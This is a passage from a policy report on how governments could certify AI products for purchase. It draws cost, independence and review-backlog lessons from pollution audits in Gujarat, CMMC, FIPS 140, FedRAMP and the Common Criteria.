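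| Independent readings in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Excess of "within the limit" results in auditors' reports over independent readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for factories in the new system. Better auditors or better training can't explain that difference, because the firms were the same.

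Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap a few extremely high readings, which they had reason to think were genuine. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. An AI purchasing rule with a single pass mark would create a different incentive, because vendors would gain most by moving from just failing to just passing.

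The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they could not tell how much random assignment would achieve without the higher pay and repeat readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomized its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, central payment without random assignment would still let factories choose a lenient auditor.

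Gujarat's original audits were probably worse than most security evaluations. The regulator gave them little more than a formal review, whereas the CMVP questions laboratories about their reports, so a similar reform of FIPS 140 would probably have less false reporting to remove. The Gujarat case is still relevant because qualifications and the threat of decertification were not enough to prevent false reporting while the client chose the auditor.

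The state adopted random assignment in 2015. Software now picks the auditors, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. Factories pay a fixed fee, which keeps the expense off the public budget, but they no longer choose their auditors. The case study gives no figures for the accuracy of audits since the change.

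### Self-assessment and the shortage of assessors in defense

The US Department of Defense has tried to move the defense industry from self-attestation to outside assessment. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defense information have had to meet 110 security requirements, and for years most of them only had to declare that they did. In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and a second factor at login. The audit covered only a few contractors, so it did not measure how common these failures were.

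The department's answer, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), uses three kinds of evaluator. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Most of those covered by the 110 requirements will eventually have to hire an accredited private assessor every three years. Government assessors assess the small group with the most sensitive work.

This reserves government staff for the cases that need them most, but the middle level requires many private assessors. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need a private assessment. On a three-year cycle, that is about 25,500 assessments a year. If 100 assessment firms shared the work equally, each would have to finish about five a week.

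The department phased in the requirement over several years, partly to allow time for training assessors. It began with self-assessments in November 2025 and scheduled the wider use of private assessments to start a year later. If the rule had taken full effect at once, even companies with good security would have been unable to bid if they couldn't find an assessor. Assessors would also have had long waiting lists, and so less reason to please any one client.

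### Who could evaluate AI models

CAISI is the obvious government evaluator for AI, but it has mostly worked with a few large developers under voluntary agreements. Requiring evaluations as a condition of purchase would cover many more products. If agencies bought 200 AI products and each needed 14 full tests a year, as in the combined approach for the writing assistant, evaluators would have to run 2,800 tests a year, each with 1,500 requests.

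Computers could send the requests and do most of the grading. If people checked a tenth of the replies at three minutes each, that would take 21,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. A government team could manage that for a routine test of one property. Designing new tests, settling disputes with vendors and finding out whether a model can help with a sophisticated cyberattack would take many more hours from people who are much harder to hire.

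The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centers provide an outside check on the classified assessments under Executive Order 14409. These centers are private organizations, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for government sponsors. The director of the NSA both sets the standard for the assessments and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, government agencies would keep the final decision.

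The centers do not depend on AI developers for income, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They already have secure facilities and technical staff. The Federation concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts. Their staff have other projects, though, and may not be available despite the existing contracts.

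The centers would also be more independent of developers than of the government. A center that relies on the Department of Defense for much of its funding might hesitate to report that a department test was badly designed, or that a model the department wanted had failed. This conflict of interest matters less when another agency is buying the product.

Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research have tested unreleased models at developers' invitation. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a developer can still decide whom to invite and how much to show them. An evaluator that needs access to future models to stay relevant may be almost as reluctant to offend a developer as one that needs the developer's fees.

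The access an evaluator needs depends on the test. For the phishing test, an ordinary account with the agency's settings is enough. To learn whether a filter is hiding a dangerous ability, the evaluator has to test the model with the filter off. To investigate why two versions of a model behave differently, the evaluator may need training records or the model's weights. A purchasing rule should specify the access required for each test. Otherwise, vendors could favor evaluators that ask for less.

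FIPS 140 laboratories already read vendors' source code, and they must protect such material even from their own employees who do not need it (Moore et al.). Developers may still refuse to hand over a leading model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model. The evaluator could work on the developer's premises instead, but somebody would have to confirm that the model tested there is the one on sale.

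Random assignment would remove the vendor's choice of evaluator, but it needs a large enough pool. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms working in its first year. If only four laboratories could run a difficult AI test and two had recently advised the vendor, only two would remain in the draw. Developers often want to hire the same specialists who could staff more laboratories. Under a rule like NVLAP's, a small laboratory could lose its accreditation if two of its specialists left.

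Private laboratories could reasonably run the routine tests, with the authority assigning each test to a laboratory at random and vendors paying a fixed fee. CAISI or the research centers could handle tests that need classified information or rare expertise. Vendors could keep choosing their own evaluators for tests that only a few laboratories can run, as long as the authority checks more of the results.

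Checking test results is easier for AI than for pollution, because an evaluator can save every reply. A second grader can mark the same replies without knowing the first grader's decisions, which would expose lenient grading. To catch an evaluator that altered or invented replies, the authority can send a new set of requests to the same version of the product. Two honest tests of a product with a 4 percent failure rate would usually give results within about 1.4 percentage points of each other. A single larger gap could be due to chance, but an evaluator whose results repeatedly favored its clients would need to explain the pattern.

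### What accreditation could test now

Experts still disagree about how to measure many properties of AI models, so an authority cannot yet accredit laboratories as competent to judge whether a model is "safe." It could instead assess them on skills that any sound evaluation requires.

An authority could adapt NVLAP's faulty-product test by training a small model to refuse phishing requests in English but help with them in Portuguese. A laboratory that tests only in English would miss the fault. The authority would need a stock of such models with different weaknesses, because laboratories would soon learn to look for any weakness it reused.

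The authority could test an evaluator's grading with 500 saved replies that a panel of experts has already marked. The set should include difficult cases, such as refusals that still give away useful advice. If the experts cannot agree on a reply, the authority should leave it out or rewrite the grading instructions.

Laboratories should have to show that they can report uncertainty and recognize when a sample is too small to determine whether a product passes. The authority could also ask two laboratories to test the same product and check whether each recorded its settings well enough for the other to repeat the test.

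A laboratory could pass all these exercises and follow a test method correctly even though the method itself is poor. To avoid giving a poor method undue authority, the scheme could accredit laboratories for one method at a time, as NVLAP does. NVLAP added requirements for testing random sources to its handbook in 2022, long after it began accrediting cryptographic laboratories. An AI scheme could likewise start with refusal tests and add others as experts agree on methods. Each certificate would have to name the method, so that buyers don't treat accreditation for phishing tests as a reason to trust a laboratory's opinion on cyberattacks.

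## Estimating the cost and who is priced out

A vendor will normally pay for a certificate only if it expects to earn the money back from public customers. Suppose a company sells agencies $2 million of software a year at a 10 percent profit margin, earning $600,000 in profit over three years. If a certificate costs $1 million and lasts three years, the company would lose $400,000 by getting one and will probably stop selling to agencies.

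### What vendors pay for

The evaluator's bill may be a small part of the total cost of certification. The company that sells case-management software may first have to change its product, for example by replacing its encryption with a certified module. Its staff then write the documentation, often with help from consultants. The company pays an assessor, and some schemes also charge for the government's review. After certification, it pays for monthly reports and yearly assessments. It also loses any sales it could have made while waiting for certification.

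The best government cost figures for FedRAMP come from *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Eight providers' estimates of what they had spent on authorizations from 2020 through 2022 ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million.

The estimates vary partly because the companies counted different costs. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own labor and contractors, and only three included changes to their infrastructure. One company's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business that counted everything reported $3 million. So the low figures probably understate the full cost.

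Eight of the providers GAO questioned said adapting their services was expensive and slow. Four of them had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in separate commercial and government versions. Two had to change their encryption to meet FIPS 140-3, so one scheme's requirements added to the cost of complying with another.

Agencies also bear costs when they sponsor a service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated its cost at about $380,000 per service, or roughly $10 million for the 27 it sponsored. The Small Business Administration estimated its cost at about $18,000 per service. The Department of Labor did not track its costs.

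In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to review a full FIPS 140 submission at Level 1, up from $8,000 in 2019, and $19,000 at Level 4. A vendor that also needs a certificate for a new random source, as Geomys did, pays another $5,500. NIST charges $2,500 to review a fix for a published vulnerability. These fees don't cover testing, and NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to the individual laboratories for their prices.

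Figures for the Common Criteria are older. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) collected sample prices from laboratories, and none exceeded $350,000 for evaluations at assurance levels 2 to 4. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documentation before testing could begin. If four employees who each cost $150,000 a year spent those six months on it, they would add $300,000 to the vendor's costs.

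*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) gives an average of $250,000 for the whole process, including internal work and certification fees. Jackson's *The Common Criteria* reported the same amount in 2007, so the newer figure may be an old estimate that nobody updated. Young's *Lecture 80*, undated university notes, gives $300,000 to $750,000 for level 4 but cites no source.

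| Scheme | Date of figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140, full submission | 2026 | $16,000 to $19,000 | NIST's review only |
| Common Criteria, levels 2 to 4 | 2006 | Up to $350,000 | The laboratory's price |
| Common Criteria, average | 2022, possibly older | $250,000 | Internal and external costs, laboratory and certification fees |
| FedRAMP, provider | 2020–2022 | $300,000 to $3.7 million | Assessor; labor and product changes in some cases |
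| FedRAMP, sponsoring agency | 2020–2022 | $12,000 to $706,000 | Agency's review; its own systems or later assessments in some cases |

Poor preparation can raise any of these figures. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited laboratory, writes in *SoK* that a badly drawn boundary is among the most expensive mistakes to fix late, because the documents and test plans all depend on it. He advises vendors to run the laboratory's tests on their own product before the laboratory does.

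### How much a vendor has to sell

A simple formula gives the public revenue a vendor needs each year to recover the cost of a certificate:

yearly revenue = certification cost ÷ (profit margin × years of validity)

Here the margin means profit before the cost of certification, and sales include only those that depend on the certificate. FedRAMP certifications have no fixed term, so the three years in the table are an assumption.

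| Certification cost | Years | Revenue needed per year at a 10 percent margin | At a 30 percent margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 (Common Criteria average) | 5 | $500,000 | $170,000 |
| $300,000 (GAO's lowest FedRAMP estimate) | 3 | $1 million | $330,000 |
| $1 million | 3 | $3.3 million | $1.1 million |
| $3.7 million (GAO's highest FedRAMP estimate) | 3 | $12.3 million | $4.1 million |

Upkeep raises these thresholds. If monthly reports and yearly assessments cost $200,000 a year, a vendor with a 10 percent margin needs another $2 million in annual sales to cover them. The $1 million certificate then requires about $5.3 million in annual sales.

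Delay has a similar effect. If a product will sell for three years and the vendor spends the first year waiting, the vendor has only two years to recover the cost. The $3.3 million in the table becomes $5 million, even without upkeep.

### Sharing one evaluation

A vendor can reach these thresholds more easily if many agencies accept the same certificate. According to GAO, FedRAMP listed 300 authorized services in April 2023, and the 24 largest agencies accounted for 1,478 uses of its authorizations. That is an average of nearly five agencies per service. With five customers, the vendor in the $1 million example needs about $670,000 a year from each.

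Because agencies can reuse each other's reviews, each has a reason to wait for another to do the first one. Four providers, two of them small businesses, told GAO that they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to pay for the initial review. FedRAMP 20x removes this obstacle by no longer requiring a sponsor.

Agencies can also undo the savings by repeating the assessment. Under *44 U.S.C. § 3609*, GSA must provide a secure way to share authorization files so that agencies can reuse them. But an agency with access to a file does not have to trust it, so FedRAMP's 2026 rules also restrict agencies from adding their own security requirements. GAO's cost figures do not separate the cost of repeated assessments from the cost of work that each agency must do for itself, such as authorizing its own systems that use the service.

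Under mutual recognition between countries, a vendor with a Common Criteria certificate at levels 1 to 4 could use it in all 22 member countries in 2006. Recognition did not extend above level 4, and GAO reports that the NSA had to test the additional features itself. According to Young, US agencies would not accept a foreign certificate at level 5 or above, so a vendor that had already paid for one abroad needed a second evaluation.

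A vendor can also rely on another company's certification. A company that runs its software on an authorized cloud platform can inherit controls such as the data center's physical security, which its assessor does not have to test again. Under FIPS 140, a company can sell another firm's certified module under its own name. NIST charges $2,500 to review a rebranding, less than a sixth of the fee for a new Level 1 module.

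### Do fixed costs entrench large vendors?

Fixed costs favor vendors with large public sales, who are not always large companies. A specialist firm with $15 million a year in federal revenue could recover even GAO's highest figure for the cost of FedRAMP, not counting upkeep. A much bigger company that expects only $500,000 from agencies might decide not to apply. But the bigger company could afford to lose money for a few years to enter the market, which a start-up usually can't.

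Data on who holds certificates also offers weak evidence that cost keeps some companies out. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) examined the public list of Common Criteria products and found that companies with high profit margins were more likely to have certified products. A database start-up told the researchers that a cost above $100,000 was too much for a company at its stage. But high margins may not be the cause, because companies that make security equipment for governments may have both high margins and customers who insist on certificates.

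Lists of certified products also omit companies that never applied. GAO's FedRAMP sample has the same problem because it included only providers that had pursued an authorization. Three of the eight providers that gave cost estimates were small businesses, so small firms can get through the process. But GAO deliberately included small businesses in its sample, and we can't infer from their presence how many others gave up.

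The number of products evaluated under the Common Criteria grew despite the cost. The US program had about 20 evaluated products in January 2002, six months before the purchase requirement for national security systems took effect, and 127 by February 2006. But 7 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that some products they needed were not on the list. Buyers therefore lost some choice, though these figures do not show whether small vendors were hurt more than large ones.

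Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, thought the price was too high for what buyers got. He told GCN (2007) that the evaluations would be acceptable if they cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, and that vendors would do better to spend the money improving their products.

### What an AI evaluation might cost

Routine tests of a chatbot could meet Paller's price. The combined approach for the writing assistant requires 14 full tests a year, or 21,000 requests. At two cents to send and grade each request by computer, computing costs $420. If people check a tenth of the replies at three minutes each, the work takes 105 hours and costs $10,500 at $100 an hour. The total is about $11,000 a year before the laboratory's overhead, and a vendor with a 10 percent margin could cover it with $110,000 in public sales.

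These prices are assumptions, and tests of AI agents could cost far more. An agent may work for hours on one task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. If each run costs $20 in computing, the same 21,000 runs cost $420,000, and the vendor needs $4.2 million in sales. To reduce this cost, an authority would have to use fewer tasks or test less often, and accept more uncertainty about the result.

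Expert work is expensive even when an evaluator does it only once per model. Suppose specialists paid $200 an hour spend 1,000 hours testing whether a model can help with a sophisticated cyberattack, and use $50,000 of computing. The test would cost $250,000, the same as the average Common Criteria evaluation.

But the AI vendor has less time to recover the money. At a 10 percent margin, a vendor needs $500,000 a year in public sales to cover a certificate that lasts five years. If it replaces the model after six months and needs a new test, it needs $5 million a year. A short product life could therefore exclude more AI vendors than the price of a single evaluation does. An authority could reduce the cost by running a cheap screening test on each new model and repeating the expert work only if the model's abilities had clearly grown.

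### Resellers and open-weight models

Several companies may sell products built on the same model. If ten resellers each commissioned the expert test, they would spend $2.5 million in total and get much the same results. If they shared one expert test of the model and each paid $11,000 for routine tests of its own product, they would spend $360,000 in total.

This works like inherited controls in FedRAMP, but AI products can inherit less because a test of the model alone does not cover a reseller's filters or tools. A cheap rebranding procedure would be safe only if the reseller changed only the product's name.

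Resellers may also lack information that an evaluator needs. Device makers have had this problem with random sources built into other companies' chips. They cannot document these sources themselves, and Patel reports that the chip suppliers often refuse to do so. An AI reseller would have the same problem if an evaluator asked for the model's training records. The authority could let developers send these records to the evaluator without showing them to the reseller, but it could not make an unwilling developer cooperate.

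The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from agencies and so have no reason to pay for the test. A company that sells a service based on the model could pay for it, but competitors could then download the same weights and rely on the same certificate. Each company would prefer to wait for another to pay, much as agencies wait for another to sponsor a cloud service. The scheme could require later sellers to reimburse the first for part of the cost. If an agency downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, there is no seller, so the agency or a public fund would have to pay.

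### Three ways to pay

Suppose agencies spend $1 billion a year on 40 AI products, and each product needs one $250,000 expert test a year. The tests cost $10 million a year. The authority could charge vendors equal amounts, charge them in proportion to their public-sector revenue, or pay for the tests from the public budget.

| Method | Vendor with $2 million in public sales | Vendor with $200 million in public sales | Public budget |
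|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $250,000 | $250,000 | Nothing |
| Fee of 1 percent of public revenue | $20,000 | $2 million | Nothing |
| Publicly funded testing | Nothing | Nothing | $10 million |

A flat fee is simple and predictable, but at a 10 percent margin the small vendor earns only $200,000 on its sales, so it would lose money by applying. Flat fees work better for FIPS 140 because NIST's charge is low and a certificate normally lasts five years.

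A fee scaled to revenue from public-sector sales would keep small vendors in the market. It would also fund tests of open-weight models that nobody sells, though the vendors paying the fee would probably object to funding the evaluation of a free competitor. The authority would have to decide how to count sales through resellers and sales of larger products in which AI is one feature. New vendors have no public-sector revenue yet, so the authority would have to collect from them after their first sales.

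Public funding removes the cost barrier completely, but it makes the scheme depend on yearly budgets and gives vendors little reason not to submit weak products. The US Common Criteria program struggled to meet growing demand even though vendors paid the laboratories. The number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006, while in a single year the program lost about ten of the people who checked the laboratories' work. GAO reports that the program planned to seek legislation letting it charge for those checks and hire more staff.

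The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees. A rule that took effect in August 2026 put fixed caps on its service fees to make costs more predictable for applicants (NRC, 2026). A cap would help small AI vendors in the same way, but someone else would have to pay when a test cost more than expected.

For AI, the fee scaled to revenue seems best for expensive expert tests, and a flat fee would be enough for routine ones. The authority could pay the laboratories from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also charge extra for incomplete applications, as NIST does when a poor report takes more time to review. Under any of these arrangements, vendors would pass some of the cost on in their prices, so agencies would pay part of it.

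## Keeping the review queue short

A vendor that can afford a certificate may still get it too late to be much use. Under FIPS 140, the vendor spends time preparing the module and having a laboratory test it, then waits for a government reviewer, then answers the reviewer's comments. An authority has to measure the time each stage takes separately, because hiring more reviewers won't speed up a slow laboratory.

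Lawlor (2025) says in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* that a typical Level 1 validation takes about a year, including two to four months of testing. He blames the queue for the delay. He was presenting for Lightship Security, the laboratory that tested the Go module.

### OpenSSL 3.5, from release to certificate

OpenSSL 3.5, released in April 2025, was the encryption library's first version with post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Agencies could not rely on the new algorithms until the CMVP certified the module.

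| Date | Event | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenSSL releases version 3.5 | 0 |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenSSL announces that the module, version 3.5.4, has gone to the CMVP | 6 |
| 24 July 2026 | The CMVP is considering the laboratory's answers to its comments | 15 |
| 10 August 2026 | The laboratory has to respond again | 16 |
| November 2026 | The CMVP issues a certificate, which now covers version 3.5.9 | 19 |

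Preparation and laboratory work took about six months. The government review by the CMVP, which OpenSSL (2025) described as the last step in the process, took thirteen. The exchange of comments alone took more than three months, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of NIST's public list. OpenSSL (2023) had warned users that each round of comments takes weeks and that nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

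The previous OpenSSL module took about as long. Its laboratory had submitted it by early January 2024, and it received its certificate fourteen months later, in March 2025.

Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found few alternatives for agencies that could not wait. By December 2026, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. He also noted that most customers had to keep waiting after the certificate was issued, because companies whose products contain OpenSSL still had to add and test the new module.

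By then the certified version was already becoming outdated. On 17 November, CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government security bulletin, warned that all 3.5 versions before 3.5.10 had flaws that let an attacker disrupt a service remotely. The bulletin covers the whole library and does not specify whether the certified module contains the flaws.

### How the backlog grew

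The CMVP began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, while still reviewing modules under the old standard, FIPS 140-2. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors get certified, reports that the program had finished only 19 FIPS 140-3 modules by early 2024. In May 2024, the government's part of the process took 728 days for a FIPS 140-3 module and 393 days for a FIPS 140-2 module.

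The CMVP responded with interim certificates. A laboratory still tested the whole module, but government reviewers checked the laboratory's report "only for completeness," in NIST's words. An interim certificate lasted two years instead of five. The vendor could extend it to five years by sending a follow-up report; otherwise the module would move to the historical list. Vendors could also decline an interim certificate and wait for a full review. Corsec warned that agencies might not accept interim certificates, though NIST placed these modules on the same active list as the others.

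The program began processing interim validation requests in June 2024 and stopped accepting new ones that December. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the certificates as offering reduced assurance because the reviews were less rigorous. It adds that the queue had much improved and that the CMVP planned to start 2025 with 24 full reviews a month.

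Lawlor disagreed, saying in October 2025 that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the process. But records of individual modules suggest that the certificates did help. Three modules that joined the queue between February and June 2025 got through the government stage in 313 to 342 days, less than half the wait that Corsec reported for May 2024. Part of that gain may have come from reviewers' growing experience with the new standard.

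The interim certificates also postponed some of the work. The earliest were due to expire in June 2026, and vendors had to send follow-up reports by then to keep them. A bigger deadline followed on 21 September 2026, when all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). A vendor whose FIPS 140-3 review was unfinished that day had no active certificate to offer new customers. OpenSSL lost two certificates but kept one for its older FIPS 140-3 module, which lacks the post-quantum algorithms.

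In September 2025, a year before that deadline, the CMVP had 236 modules in process and about 15 people, by Lawlor's estimate. Vendors had listed another 243 modules as under test in laboratories. The program told laboratories it would speed up reviews of some modules, such as Level 1 software. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026.

During the federal shutdown that October, reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the staff who handled fees did not. This exposed a weak point, because NIST does not assign a reviewer until the laboratory has paid.

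Waits for a reviewer did fall, as sec-certs' records of individual modules show.

| Module | Joined the queue | Days before review began |
|---|---|---|
| Intel network controller | June 2025 | 250 |
| TuxCare GnuTLS | September 2025 | 212 |
| Wind River OpenSSL | December 2025 | 165 |

The Wind River module waited about five and a half months, so the CMVP roughly met its target for the end of 2025. It missed its mid-2026 target, because at least 37 modules were still waiting for a reviewer on 24 July.

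### Estimating a wait from the length of the queue

Most authorities don't publish how long each product waited, but an outsider can estimate the average with Little's law, a basic result in the study of queues:

average wait = number of items in the system ÷ number that leave per period

If a clinic has an average of 20 patients inside and 10 leave every hour, the average visit lasts two hours. This holds whatever order the clinic sees patients in, as long as the averages cover a long enough period and the number inside is not steadily growing or shrinking.

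Lawlor reported that the CMVP issued seven certificates in August and September 2025, or about 3.5 a month. Dividing 236 modules by 3.5 gives an average wait of 67 months, but no module was likely to wait that long. Two slow months are too short for a reliable average, and some modules leave the list without a certificate because the vendor gives up or the CMVP drops them. The program also sped up soon afterward, so modules on the September list left much faster than the earlier rate implied.

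Certificate numbers give a better estimate of output, because the CMVP assigns them roughly in sequence. The OpenSSL certificate of 11 March 2025 was number 4985, according to sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider*. A certificate dated 6 January 2026 was number 5116, and one dated 1 June was number 5294. The Go module's second certificate was number 5581, and its expiry date implies that it was issued on 13 November.

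| Period | New certificate numbers | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 to 6 January 2026 | 131 | 13 |
| 6 January to 1 June 2026 | 178 | 37 |
| 1 June to 13 November 2026 | 287 | 53 |

At 13 certificates a month, the September 2025 list implies a wait of 18 months. That is plausible, though still longer than the 10 or 11 months typical of the modules above.

The list fell from 244 modules in late July 2026 to 181 at the end of November. Dividing the average of about 215 modules by 53 certificates a month gives a wait of about four months.

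This estimate is probably too low for a module that needs a full review, because some new certificate numbers come from lighter procedures, such as putting another company's name on a certified module. sec-certs' *Oracle Linux 9 OpenSSL FIPS Provider* shows that the 1 June certificate for an Oracle version of OpenSSL runs for little more than three years, which suggests that it did not follow a new full review. If the CMVP still had about 15 people, they would have spent only about six working days on each certificate in 2026. If only half of the new numbers came from full reviews, the estimate would rise to eight months.

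Individual cases are consistent with a figure between the two. The second Go module took nearly seven months. SafeLogic, which sells certified encryption software, submitted a module on 19 May 2026 that was still in the comment stage on 30 November. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) nevertheless credits the program with reducing its backlog.

### Where modules wait now

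NIST's list for 30 November 2026 gives a status for 172 of the 181 modules.

| Stage | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 13 |
| In review | 69 |
| Comments: laboratory must respond | 52 |
| Comments: CMVP must respond | 19 |
| Waiting for a corrected submission | 13 |
| Billing or final paperwork | 6 |

The queue of modules waiting for a reviewer has nearly disappeared. It held 13 modules, nine of which had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all solid-state drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025.

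However, a module can be listed as "in review" while nobody is reading its report. The first Go module spent about four months at that stage before its laboratory received comments, and the laboratory told Geomys that such a delay was not unusual. The CMVP may have moved part of the queue into the review stage by assigning reviewers earlier. Some modules on the November list had been in review since August or earlier.

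More than a third of the modules were waiting for a laboratory or vendor to act. Adding government reviewers would not directly speed these up, though better initial reports might.

### FedRAMP's shorter review

FedRAMP reduced its queue faster. In mid-2024, more than 75 cloud services that already had an agency's approval were waiting for FedRAMP's own review. By July 2025, the queue had fewer than 15 services and a typical review took under five weeks, according to FedRAMP (2025). The program had authorized more than 100 services in six months, after averaging fewer than 50 a year for five years.

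Little's law gives a similar answer. With 15 in the queue and about 17 completed a month, the wait is just under four weeks. At the old rate of 50 a year, a queue of 75 means a wait of a year and a half.

FedRAMP attributes the acceleration to an order from the new administration to show major progress within six months. It did not report how much came from extra staff and how much from shorter reviews. The redesigned 20x process can't have contributed much, since its first authorizations came only that July.

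FedRAMP could keep its review short because an agency had already accepted the risk, whereas a fault the CMVP's reviewers miss may go straight into use. The five weeks also don't include the time the company, its assessor and the sponsoring agency spent beforehand.

### Automating FIPS 140 reviews

NIST has been trying to automate module validation for more than five years. It invited companies to join the project in a Federal Register notice (2021), put a demonstration server online in 2025 and published a draft report in April 2026. As of the project's latest update, NIST was considering public comments on the draft.

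The project changes how laboratories send evidence. Usually, a reviewer reads a long report to find out which tests the laboratory ran and whether the results support each claim. NIST's *New Publication* describes a system in which laboratories submit test evidence as structured data, through a standard connection, to modernized computing infrastructure. Software can then check the submission against set rules. If a laboratory omitted the result of a required self-test, for example, the software could reject the file within minutes instead of leaving a reviewer to notice the gap months later. Lawlor says the pilots also cover the exchange of comments.

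People still have to do the work that needs judgment. Testers must read the source code and examine tamper seals, and reviewers must decide whether the vendor drew the boundary sensibly and whether an unusual design meets the standard. Language models may take over some of this work. CMVP staff, laboratories and vendors planned to discuss at an October 2026 conference how such models might change reviews, according to *Join wolfSSL at FIPS 'n' Chips 2026, October 26-27 in Austin, Texas!* (Ishikiriyama, 2026).

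Automation probably explains little of the CMVP's faster output so far. Lawlor described the system as a prototype in October 2025, and NIST was still presenting a plan for adopting it in April 2026, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*.

An AI scheme could start with the automated checks that NIST is now trying to add. The requests, replies and grades in a model evaluation are already data. If the authority defines a file format before accepting submissions, software can check that the evaluator sent all 1,500 requests, used the declared settings and calculated the failure rate correctly. Reviewers can then focus on whether the requests were suitable and the grading was sound.

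### How long an AI model can wait

Suppose a developer replaces its main model every six months. A review as short as FedRAMP's in 2025 would leave agencies almost five months to use a model before its successor appears. A review as long as the second Go module's would end after the successor went on sale. A thirteen-month review, like OpenSSL 3.5's, would end after the developer had replaced the model twice. These figures exclude testing time.

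An agency doesn't always need the newest model. A chatbot that answers questions about disability benefits could run well on a year-old certified model, if the vendor still offers it. Delays matter more for work such as finding software flaws, because attackers can use newer models as soon as they come out. For most purchases, finishing the government's review within a month of the laboratory's report would be a reasonable goal.

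### Sizing an evaluation office

To meet that goal, an office needs enough staff time to cover the work that arrives. Suppose it receives ten laboratory reports a month, or 120 a year, and each takes four weeks of one reviewer's time, including comments. The office then needs 480 reviewer-weeks a year. If each reviewer has 44 working weeks after leave and training, it needs 11 reviewers.

Now suppose it can hire only nine or ten.

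| Reviewers | Reports finished per year | Backlog after one year | Backlog after three years | Wait for a reviewer after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 21 | 63 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 110 | 10 | 30 | 3.3 months |
| 11 | 121 | 0 | 0 | None, if reports arrive evenly |

An office with ten reviewers has 91 percent of the staff it needs. It might seem to be coping after a year, but after three years a new model would spend more than half of its six-month life waiting for a reviewer.

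The backlog is slow to clear. Two more reviewers would bring the office to 12, enough to finish 132 reports a year, but the office would still need two and a half years to clear 30 waiting reports while keeping up with new ones. To clear them in six months, it would need 17 reviewers for that period.

Even 11 reviewers would leave almost no slack. Reports arrive in bunches, often because several developers release models in the same month, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and review times, 12 reviewers would keep the long-run average wait for a reviewer to about three weeks, and 13 would reduce it to about one week. With 12 or 13 reviewers, some will occasionally be idle, and whoever sets the office's budget may be tempted to cut their positions.

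The quality of the reports matters as much as the number of reviewers. If poor reports raised the average review from four weeks to five, ten reviewers would finish 88 reviews a year, and the backlog would grow by 32 a year instead of 10.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Provisional certificates let vendors sell while they wait for the full review, and they are easier to justify when an independent laboratory has already tested the product. A provisional certificate that lasted two years would be far too long for AI, because a model replaced after six months would never need the full review, and most models would only ever have the provisional certificate. The authority could limit provisional certificates to 60 days and to products that cannot do much harm, but it would have to keep renewing them unless it had enough staff to finish the reviews in that time.

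Sorting products by risk saves more work. Suppose 80 of the 120 yearly reports concern simple products, such as a tool that summarizes public documents, and reviewers spend one week on each. The other 40 still get four weeks each. The total falls from 480 reviewer-weeks to 240. Vendors would have a reason to describe their products as simple, so the office could give a full review to a random tenth of those described as simple. That would add 24 reviewer-weeks, and six reviewers could handle all the reports.

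The CMVP's faster treatment of Level 1 software follows the same reasoning, but the security level is only a rough guide to risk. OpenSSL's module is Level 1, and a fault in it could affect a very large number of products. An AI scheme should sort products by what they can do and how many people will depend on them. A model that can send payments should get a full review even if its vendor changed only a few lines of the system prompt.

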